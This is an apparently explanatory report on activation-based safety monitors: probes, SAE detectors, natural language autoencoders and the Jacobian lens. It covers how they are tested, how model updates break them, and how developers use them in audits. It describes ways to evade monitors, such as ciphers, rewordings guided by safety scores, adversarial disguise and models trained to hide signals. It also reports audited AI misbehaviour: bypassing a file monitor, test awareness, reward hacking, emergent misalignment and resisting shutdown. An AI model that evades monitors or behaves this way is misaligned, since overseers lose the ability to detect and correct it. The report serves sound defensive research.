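A business that uses a closed model through an API sends and receives only text, so it can't read or steer the model's activations. It can rely on the provider's own monitor, whose thresholds it probably can't change. It can pass the conversation through a sidecar on its own servers, as Goodfire and Rakuten did for personal data. Or it can move to an open model on a host that gives access to the model's internals. Goodfire tried selling such access through Ember, which supported Llama 3.3 70B and which Goodfire announced as the first hosted API for this kind of interpretability work.

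A sidecar lets the business pass, hold, review or block a reply if the stream goes through its own servers before reaching the user. The business can't use the sidecar to steer the reply, because editing the sidecar's activations doesn't affect the model that writes the answer. The sidecar also has to interpret text about as well as that model does. Otherwise, an attacker can get past the monitor by getting a powerful model to answer in a cipher that an 8-billion-parameter sidecar can't decode.

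A provider could partly close this gap by returning a safety score with each reply, which would let customers set their own thresholds without seeing any activations. But attackers would see the scores too, and could use them to find rewordings that score lower. A coarse answer, such as "flagged" or "not flagged", would reveal less to attackers but give honest customers less control.

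## Testing before release and after each model update

A monitor can do well on its builders' test data but fail on other kinds of input. Google DeepMind found this when it built activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe missed 14% of these requests in short prompts but 99% in very long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how the team found such failures and fixed some of them, and its findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. SAE detectors have not yet been publicly tested this broadly.

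The eight tests below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most. Each needs its own scores, because an average can hide a complete failure. If 5% of attacks come in long prompts, and a monitor misses all of them but catches 90% of the rest, its overall recall is still 85.5%.

### Held-out data

The first test runs the detector on examples that were not used to build it, preferably from sources that were not used either. It shows whether the detector has learned quirks of its training data, such as the question marks that Smith and colleagues found in only one of their datasets. An AUROC near 1 on familiar sources that drops sharply on a source left out of training is a sign of this problem.

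Test examples can also leak into training indirectly. The DeepMind team made 2,147 long attack prompts by surrounding short attacks with code, but 1,711 of them matched requests in the short training data. They dropped those and kept the other 436. Leaks can enter an SAE detector at more points, because its builders choose features, weight them and set a threshold, and each of these steps can overfit.

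### Real traffic

Users' messages differ from any dataset in length, format and subject, as Rakuten found when it moved from synthetic to real messages. The first sign of trouble is often a higher false-positive rate. A threshold that flagged 0.1% of test prompts may flag 1% of real ones, even if AUROC stays the same. Running the monitor in shadow mode measures this change without affecting users. DeepMind simulated the shift in data before release by training on harmless traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another.

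Recall is harder to measure on live traffic, because unsafe messages are rare and unlabelled. If one message in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten, and a monitor with 90% recall would miss about one. Reviewers will probably find more misses by reading messages that scored just below the threshold.

An SAE can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that these inputs activate more features and often have a larger reconstruction error. A team could log both numbers every day and investigate any rise. The feature count is useless with a TopK SAE because it is fixed in advance. Neither number distinguishes a harmful message from one that is merely new.

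### Long inputs

The table gives the main results from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. DeepMind trained the probes only on short prompts, except where noted. The long prompts each consisted of a short request and enough code to bring the total close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
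|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, scored with MultiMax | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
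| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The worst result comes from averaging across the prompt's tokens. Twenty harmful tokens make up 2% of a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.002% of a 900,000-token one, where they barely change the average.

The attention probe gives relevant tokens more weight, but the weights have to add up to one. Suppose each harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. Twenty harmful tokens then have 98% of the weight among 1,000 harmless tokens and 6% among 900,000. If harmful tokens have a value of 5 and harmless ones −2, the score falls from 4.9 to −1.6, and a threshold of zero no longer catches the attack. (The paper's text says that these weights cause too many alarms on long inputs, but its results show the opposite: this probe flagged no ordinary long prompts and missed most of the attacks.)

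MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, avoids dilution by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions and adding up the results. But a long prompt also gives harmless tokens more chances to score highly, which explains the 44% false-positive rate. The team's preferred probe is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and keeps the highest:

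score = max_t ( Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j ), with both sums over the ten tokens ending at t

Here a_j is a token's attention weight and v_j is its value. A harmful passage of ten tokens fills a window however long the prompt is, and a single odd token usually has less influence than it would under a plain maximum. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, tried about 2,500 designs and independently found solutions similar to MultiMax.

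Varied training data can fix the same failure. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory. The researchers concluded that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied data. No probe did best on every test. The random starting weights mattered less than the architecture. The researchers trained 100 copies of each probe from different random weights, and choosing the best copy on validation data typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best architecture's typical error was 3.9 points below the linear probe's.

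The same arithmetic applies to SAE detectors, whether they average feature strengths or act on the highest token score, as NExT-Guard does. A rolling window would work on feature scores without modification, but whether the features stay reliable hundreds of thousands of tokens into a prompt is untested. SAEs are often trained on much shorter texts. For example, the SAE in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) was trained on 1,024-token passages. Rakuten's system avoids the problem by processing messages in short chunks, but each chunk lacks the earlier context.

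### Many-turn conversations

In a many-turn attack, the intent becomes clear only over several messages. A monitor that relies on one telling phrase will catch a smaller share of these attacks than of single-prompt attacks with the same aim. DeepMind's preferred probe missed 26% of many-turn attacks, compared with 9% of short ones. Its training data included only 41 many-turn attacks.

The opposite failure is to flag any conversation that drifts towards a sensitive subject. A linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of many-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations written to develop in a similar way. A test on attacks alone would not have revealed these false alarms. The preferred probe flagged 11.5% of the harmless conversations, apparently seven of 61, since every rate published for this set is a multiple of 1/61.

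Ordinary SAE features describe single tokens, so some properties of a whole turn may have no feature. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation of each turn. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary features showed only that the text was about digits and numbers. The researchers picked their examples by hand and aimed to describe transcripts, not block them. Averaging would also dilute a short harmful phrase, so turn-level features look more like a supplement to token-level ones. A team would need to train an SAE on turn averages, since an ordinary one reconstructed them with a relative error of 0.355, compared with 0.097 for the one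 trained on them.

### Agent tasks

An agent reads web pages, files and tool results, so a harmful instruction may come from text the user didn't write. A detector built on chat prompts can miss it. The team can find these misses by reporting recall separately for user messages, tool results and the agent's own actions. This test needs particular care with SAE features, because hidden instructions were the SAE probe's main weakness in Fomin's comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemini study covers only prompts, so it provides no evidence about actions.

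False alarms also add up over an agent's steps, as they do over the tokens of a reply. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will interrupt 18% of harmless 200-step tasks, and users will notice that rate rather than the rate per step.

### Other languages

A detector calibrated in English may barely respond in another language. Its false-positive rate in that language will then look excellent even though its recall is poor. In a small example from *Safe-SAIL*, three features weakened on a Hindi request and the model complied.

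Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, looked for features that predict harmful or harmless answers in three chat models and eight languages. The features were most informative in late layers but most shared across languages in middle layers, so the layer that works best in English may be a bad choice for a multilingual service. English also had the most isolated safety features, which is a problem for teams that choose their features in English.

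Steering also requires checking that the model still answers in the expected language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the directions of safety features overlapped with those of features that identify the language, and editing the safety features could make the model answer in a different language. In Gemma-2-9B, the two sets of directions were mostly separate. They measured language switching by counting how many lines of each answer were in the expected language, which any team could copy. They passed only the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer, so reconstruction error may have caused some of the loss of fluency they measured.

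### Harmless text on sensitive subjects

DeepMind's cybersecurity experts collected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach happened or whether a piece of code has weaknesses. The preferred probe flagged 6.7% of them, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts, and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1%. Testers can detect this failure by comparing a detector's false-positive rate on such questions with its rate on ordinary prompts. The failure has little effect on AUROC over all traffic, because such questions are a small share of the total. In the *PGuard* tests, NExT-Guard often flagged harmless responses that sounded dangerous, so SAE detectors are clearly prone to this failure too.

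The acceptable number of these false alarms is a policy decision. The DeepMind team combined its results into a single test error that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as much as a missed attack.

The detectors' ranking depends on the weights. With these weights, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.0% and the preferred probe 2.6%. When a missed attack counted for only a fifth as much, the probe had the lower error, 0.9% against Gemini's 1.3%, but at its new threshold it missed twice as many short attacks. A combined score is therefore of little use to a team that would weight the errors differently.

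The probe and the prompted model can also be combined. DeepMind used the probe's result when its score was clearly low or high and sent the remaining prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either detector alone, and one setting beat Flash with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. The researchers plotted these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, and most of the error bars overlap, so the reduction in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy. The same arrangement should work with an SAE detector if its uncertain scores mark the cases it gets wrong, but this hasn't been tested.

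### Deliberate attack

Someone who optimises inputs against a detector can defeat it. This vulnerability shows up in tests as lower recall on disguised requests than on the same requests in plain form. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the preferred probe missed 42% of automatically disguised attacks, compared with 9% of plain ones, and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The paper states that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. There is no reason to expect a detector with human-readable features to be safer.

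A fair test of attacks on a monitor also has to check the model's answer, because disguising a request may remove what made it harmful. DeepMind counted an attack as successful only if the monitor failed to flag it and the answer was at least as harmful as a reference answer to the original request.

Training a model against its own monitor may teach it to hide the signal that the monitor detects. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites several studies in which models learned to evade monitors. If the alarm rate falls while an independent check of the outputs finds as much harm as before, the model may be evading its monitor. A team can guard against this by keeping monitor scores out of the model's training and reserving one detector for tests alone.

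### What a model update does to a monitor

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes the activations that a monitor reads, but the monitor and its threshold stay the same. Shire and Kim measured the effect on linear probes. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a newer public version, and changed nothing else.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. After a later update of the chat model, the monitor flagged almost no harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006 in these comparisons.

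AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when an update changes the scores but not their order. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which flags 1% of them. If an update turns every score s into 0.8 + 1.2s, AUROC stays the same, but the harmless scores now have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.2, so the old threshold flags 10% of them.

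Shire and Kim reset the threshold after a model update using only 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which they ran through the updated model. This brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target without new labels. The stored prompts need protection from tampering, because a few harmful ones among them can push the new threshold far too high.

A new threshold cannot help if the update has also made the monitor worse at ranking examples. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested probes for four kinds of content on two chat models. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA did so in 43%, and fine-tuning a quantised model in 54%. Probes for personal data degraded most, and probes for harmful requests lost a median of 10 points of recall at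 a 1% false-positive rate.

These results are worse than Shire and Kim's, possibly in part because the probes differed. Duan's probes used only the last token and at most 700 training examples, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens and used 3,200 training examples. Duan also included layers that a careful builder might have rejected. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so most of the information was still in the models but represented differently.

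Duan repaired the damaged probes without labels by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones. By Duan's AUROC-based criteria, this worked in all 111 cases that needed it. But when Shire and Kim tried two such maps, one always left the false-positive rate far from its target, so the threshold needs resetting after this repair too.

An SAE detector has a cutoff for each feature and a firewall cutoff on the final score. If a model update pushes a feature below its own cutoff, resetting the firewall's cutoff does not correct this. Steering strengths also need a new sweep after the update.

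### Using an old dictionary on a new model

The evidence on whether SAEs still work after fine-tuning depends on what researchers measure. An SAE can usually still reconstruct the model's activations. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to reconstruct the chat version's activations. Using these reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat version, although the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance instead of 69%. These figures exclude a small share of unusually large activations, which the base SAE reconstructed badly. The method failed on the original Gemma 2B, whose chat version is unusually different from its base version.

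Tests on later Gemma models gave similar results. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base-model SAEs did almost as well on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B as SAEs trained on it. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the same SAE added 0.863 to the loss of the base Gemma 2 2B and 0.886 to that of the chat model. The increases are similar, so the SAE transferred well, but both are large, so it did not reproduce either model's activations very accurately. NExT-Guard depends on this kind of transfer if it uses public base-model SAEs, as Fang and colleagues propose.

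Individual features are less stable than reconstruction. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to compare it with the original model. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the feature strengths computed from them had a similarity as low as 0.557 in a late layer. After training on refusals, feature similarity was 0.88 in a middle layer and 0.71 in the late one.

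Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which is easily enough to switch features on or off, so the contrast is a little less striking than it looks. Chopra compared features in general and did not test a detector. Still, a safety team can't assume that its few chosen features are among the stable ones.

Further training of the SAE after a model update may not restore classifiers that use only a few of its features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two models for five rounds, each on its own generated text, which is a harsher change than most updates. The original SAEs gradually became worse at reconstructing these models' activations than those of models trained on real text, and further training of the SAEs closed most of that gap. On the smaller model, Pythia-160M, classifiers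 that used all the features also recovered, but those that used only the best one, two or five did not. Results on Gemma-2-2B varied by layer.

Retraining an SAE can restore reconstruction quality without restoring the original features, because many sets of directions span the same space. If a weapons concept lay along one feature and the retrained SAE has two features at 45 degrees on either side of it, the concept activates each at 0.71 of its original strength. The reconstruction is just as good, but neither feature alone matches the old detector, so the team has to select and test features again.

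The training can take fairly little compute. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral SAE with 5 million tokens and got reconstruction similar to that of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. They did not check whether its features were as easy to interpret. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that starting a larger model's SAE from a smaller model's converted SAE can halve the compute needed for training.

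### What a deployment report should contain

The most useful figure is recall at a false-positive rate fixed in advance, because AUROC and F1 can look good at a threshold nobody could afford to use. The report should also include:

- The exact versions of the model, the SAE and the feature list, with the layer, the thresholds and the date of the last test.
- Recall at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%, separately for each type of harm, language, input length and source of text. The number of examples belongs beside each figure: 85 attacks caught out of 100 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 77% to 91%.
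- The false-positive rate on real traffic, per conversation or agent task, and on harmless text about each sensitive subject.
- The same figures for an activation probe and a small fine-tuned classifier trained on the same data.
- The number of harmful tokens released before the alarm, the added delay and the added computation.
- The hours and attempts that attackers spent, what they knew about the defence, and how many attacks produced harmful answers.
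- For steering, the capability lost on tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, the rise in refusals of safe requests, and any change in the variety or language of the text.
- After each update, the false-positive rate and recall at the old threshold, then at the new one.

Testers need to report two figures for capability loss, one for all users and one for the users whose answers the filter changes. If a filter applied the milder Phi-3 Mini clamp, which lowered MMLU scores by about 10 points, to only 1% of harmless prompts, the average loss would be about 0.1 points, but the people who sent those prompts would still get a model that scores about 10 points lower.

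## What developers use these tools for now

The leading AI developers have published more about using SAEs in audits than in live filters. In an audit, researchers test a model before release or investigate something strange it did. A person checks each finding before anyone acts on it, so some errors are tolerable. Suppose a quarter of a feature's flags are correct. An auditor who reads the twenty transcripts on which the feature was most active would get five real leads and spend an hour or two on the rest. A filter that used the same feature to block requests would refuse three harmless ones for every harmful one it stopped.

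Misses also matter less in an audit as long as other people are searching the same model with other methods, but they are more serious if the audit finds nothing and the developer takes that as a sign of safety.

### Features in the Claude Mythos Preview audit

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card, which reports its tests of the model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card's work on the model's internals, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through a snapshot of the model. The feature numbers run past 1.6 million, so the dictionary was very large. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the model's behaviour.

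One automated pipeline searched transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and flagged those in which a feature's activity reached the 99th percentile. These included episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. In one, the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active on words such as "dishonest". In another, an early version of the model exploited a file-monitoring tool with a trick the model called "sneaky", and features for backdoors, software vulnerabilities and malware were active.

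A guilt feature that is active on the word "dishonest" may be responding only to the word. This matters little in an audit, because the feature only has to select the transcript from a very large set. The auditor can then read it and see that the model was getting around a restriction. The same threshold would make a poor alarm, because it would flag 1% of conversations even on a day when nobody did anything wrong.

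The audit also found that features for forbidden actions could have opposite effects at different strengths. At moderate strength they promoted the action, and at high strength their negative associations triggered a refusal. This is a hazard for operators who want to steer the model, because turning a very active "security bypass" feature down to moderate strength could make the model comply instead of refusing.

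*White-Box Interpretability* also lists the limitations of the work. Anthropic studied several early versions of the model, which may behave differently from the final one; the SAEs may have been too small to capture every relevant feature; and a feature's effects can change during later training. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger that Mythos Preview might act harmfully on its own, Anthropic draws some further reassurance from the "limited amount" of work it had done on the internals of recent models. Most of the assessment depends on other evidence, such as behavioural tests, monitoring of training and experience with earlier models.

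### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

SAEs contributed little to the best-known success of this kind of auditing. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a strategy statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

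The steering vector was a simple difference:

x′ = x − α(x_test − x_real)

Here x_test is the activation on a prompt such as "you're in a test", x_real is the activation on a prompt about talking to a real user, and α sets the strength. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) stressed that a single pair of prompts had been enough. SAEs did not beat this vector, although the field had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for such concepts.

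The 8% does not measure how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in ordinary use, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the test, and steering can also change behaviour in other ways. But the unsteered result was uninformative, so even a crude intervention improved the audit. Any damage to the model's answers affected only test transcripts, not customers.

### OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment

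OpenAI used an SAE to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compared the model's features before and after the harmful training. Several features that seemed to represent a misaligned character had become more active. One of them, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled the behaviour most strongly and could help predict whether a model would show it.

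An SAE is well suited to this task because nobody knew in advance to look for a "toxic persona", so nobody had a labelled dataset of its activations. Once the feature had explained the problem, though, further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore the model's alignment, without using an SAE.

### Natural language autoencoders

Someone still has to work out what an SAE feature means. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids that step by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

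An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. This is the reconstruction term of an SAE's loss, with a passage of text in place of a list of feature strengths. Because text consists of separate tokens, the error can't flow back through it to the verbalizer as an ordinary gradient. The researchers therefore train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for descriptions that give a low error.

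The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of text written by Claude, so the verbalizer tends to write sensible prose. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

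During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs helped explain why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The auditors suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. It would have been hard to write a probe for this problem beforehand.

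In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output quickly suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. The auditors then used SAE features to trace the computation, and the features supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for the tool's 92.

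#### A contest between NLAs and SAEs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the two methods on a model that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit most of those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so. An AI agent had to find the underlying cause of this behavior.

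Agents with an NLA could find it even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. They showed the agent a feature for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the broader idea of exploiting a biased scorer. In earlier work, an SAE whose training data included the invented documents had helped agents with this task. The NLA may have had an advantage because its two halves began as copies of the misaligned model and so already contained what that model had learned. Its success also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but not their common cause.

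#### Thoughts the model does not write down

The most useful audit result concerns signs of test awareness that don't appear in a model's answers. For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and used a second model to check whether any of the 50 descriptions showed awareness of a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had at least one such description. In seven of those ten, the model's responses never mentioned suspecting a test.

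The measure is good for comparisons but not for exact rates. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the detector had picked up the subject of the conversation rather than the model's view of its own situation. On a test involving blackmail, it measured less awareness than the model openly expressed, because a sample of 50 random tokens seldom included any from the relevant passage.

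#### Why an NLA makes a poor live monitor

NLAs invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs on several neighbouring tokens. An auditor can use these rules of thumb and check the original text, but an automatic filter could block a question about pesticides because a description named a nerve agent. No one can trace an invented detail to its source, because the verbalizer is itself a language model, whereas a probe or an SAE feature is a simple calculation on the activation.

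The amount of computation is an even bigger obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, using a verbalizer with the same architecture as the model under study, so describing every token of a 500-token reply would take about 250,000 tokens. By comparison, computing all 32,768 features of the SAE in the earlier estimate would add under 2% to the work of an 8-billion-parameter model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. At the end of a cascade, an NLA could still describe a few tokens that a probe had flagged, but at 50 tokens a second each description would take ten seconds to write.

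### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. Its readings are shorter than an NLA's and take much less computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presented the method two months after the NLA paper, which also came from Anthropic.

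The calculation starts with a small change to the activation h on token t at layer ℓ. That change alters the final-layer activation on the same token and on every later token t′. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes the effect. The researchers averaged these matrices over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. Reading an activation means multiplying it by J_ℓ and then by W_U, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

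Unlike an SAE, the lens needs no dictionary training or labelling, because each of its directions corresponds to a known word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read search results that contained hidden instructions, the lens showed that the model had identified them as an attack. In some alignment tests, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing their directions could bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise suppressed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens returned words including "secretly" and "trick".

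A live monitor could use the lens with very little computation. Each row of the combined matrix W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one word, so tracking 20 words takes 20 linear readings. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that is about 164,000 operations per token. Reading a full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take about 1.1 billion operations, roughly 7% of the work of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the resources the tool uses, likewise found that monitoring a small list of words adds almost no overhead during generation.

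The lens has other weaknesses as a safety filter. In its basic form, it covers only concepts that match a single token, which excludes many chemical names and most phrases, although extensions can handle some of these. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It also measures a tendency to mention a concept, so a poison-control adviser's answer could raise the score for "poison" as much as a murderer's would. A probe can learn that difference from matched examples, but the lens can't because it uses no labels.

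It may also work less well on small models. The forum post *J-Lens* compared it with the logit lens, an older method that applies W_U directly to the activations of earlier layers. The older method did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 is tiny and old by current standards, so this doesn't refute the results on Claude, but a company that wants to use the newer lens on a small sidecar model should test it there first.

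### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's September 2026 work on reward hacking is closer to live monitoring. Like the company's monitors on Baseten, it uses probes instead of SAE features. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing what the people who set it wanted, for instance by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three open models and three agent benchmarks, and reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The behaviours ranged from reasoning about hidden tests to copying remembered solutions, so most cases were probably much milder than a break-in.

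The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by computing the average difference in activations between two groups of simple, invented coding examples. To check whether it represented more than "bad code", they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. They found a passage about computers designed to do well in speed tests rather than in real use, and another about an image-translation system that hid information for itself in a faint signal. People also label SAE features by reading the examples that activate them most strongly, so this method uses part of the SAE workflow without an SAE.

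Goodfire reports that the resulting probes catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. False alarms are also less of a problem during training, where cheating is so common that most alarms should be correct, unlike on live traffic. A false alarm might pause a run or lead an engineer to check a sound task, while a correct one could reveal an impossible task that encourages cheating.

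### What the developers now favour

In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models in favor of what they call pragmatic interpretability. They argue that a project should start from a real safety goal, choose a measurable proxy task, and try the simplest method first. They regret spending much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, because better reconstruction did not show what the SAEs could be used for.

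Their conclusion about SAEs is similar to that of the audits. SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected causes, but Nanda argues that they do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, as happened in the team's own test on harmful intent. Safety filters nearly always start with a list of known harms, so SAEs are usually the worse choice for them, though they can still help developers find harms missing from the list.

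One reader of the statement objected that people who must explain in advance how their work will be useful seldom make important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and want part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. The objection matters for SAEs because a better kind of dictionary might take years to develop without outperforming other methods along the way. But it is not a reason for a company building a filter today to prefer existing dictionaries.

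The simple methods the DeepMind team prefers include reading what a model writes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, the researchers read its written reasoning, traced the problem to confusion over conflicting instructions, and fixed it by clarifying the prompt, without needing access to the model's activations.

That approach depends on the model writing down what it is thinking, which Anthropic expects to become less dependable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team has moved from a long-term effort to break models down into understandable parts to work that could improve safety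 immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One priority is white-box monitoring, or inspecting a model's activations directly.

Lindsey writes of the urgency of "improving, evaluating, and deploying" "white-box" monitors, which include probes as well as SAEs. His wording makes clear that he doesn't regard them as finished products. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before, is blunter, describing many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. A good activation monitor becomes more valuable as models' written reasoning becomes less informative, but that doesn't improve the accuracy of any particular monitor.

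OpenAI uses activation probes as the first stage of its internal monitoring. It tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

### Steering live traffic

No provider has publicly described using SAE steering as a safeguard on live traffic. Golden Gate Claude and Goodfire's steering of Kimi K2 Thinking were demonstrations. Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5 for a safety purpose, but did so during testing and with a vector that needed no SAE. A company could be using steering privately, and might have good reasons to keep that from attackers.

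Goodfire's Ember came closest to making feature steering a commercial service, although Goodfire sold access to the tools and left customers to decide how to use them. The company now advertises a product called Silico, with versions for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. Its website's product menu does not include Ember.

According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata. Cammarata argues that a model's own neurons are already readable, so the talks are little evidence that OpenAI wants SAEs for its live safeguards.
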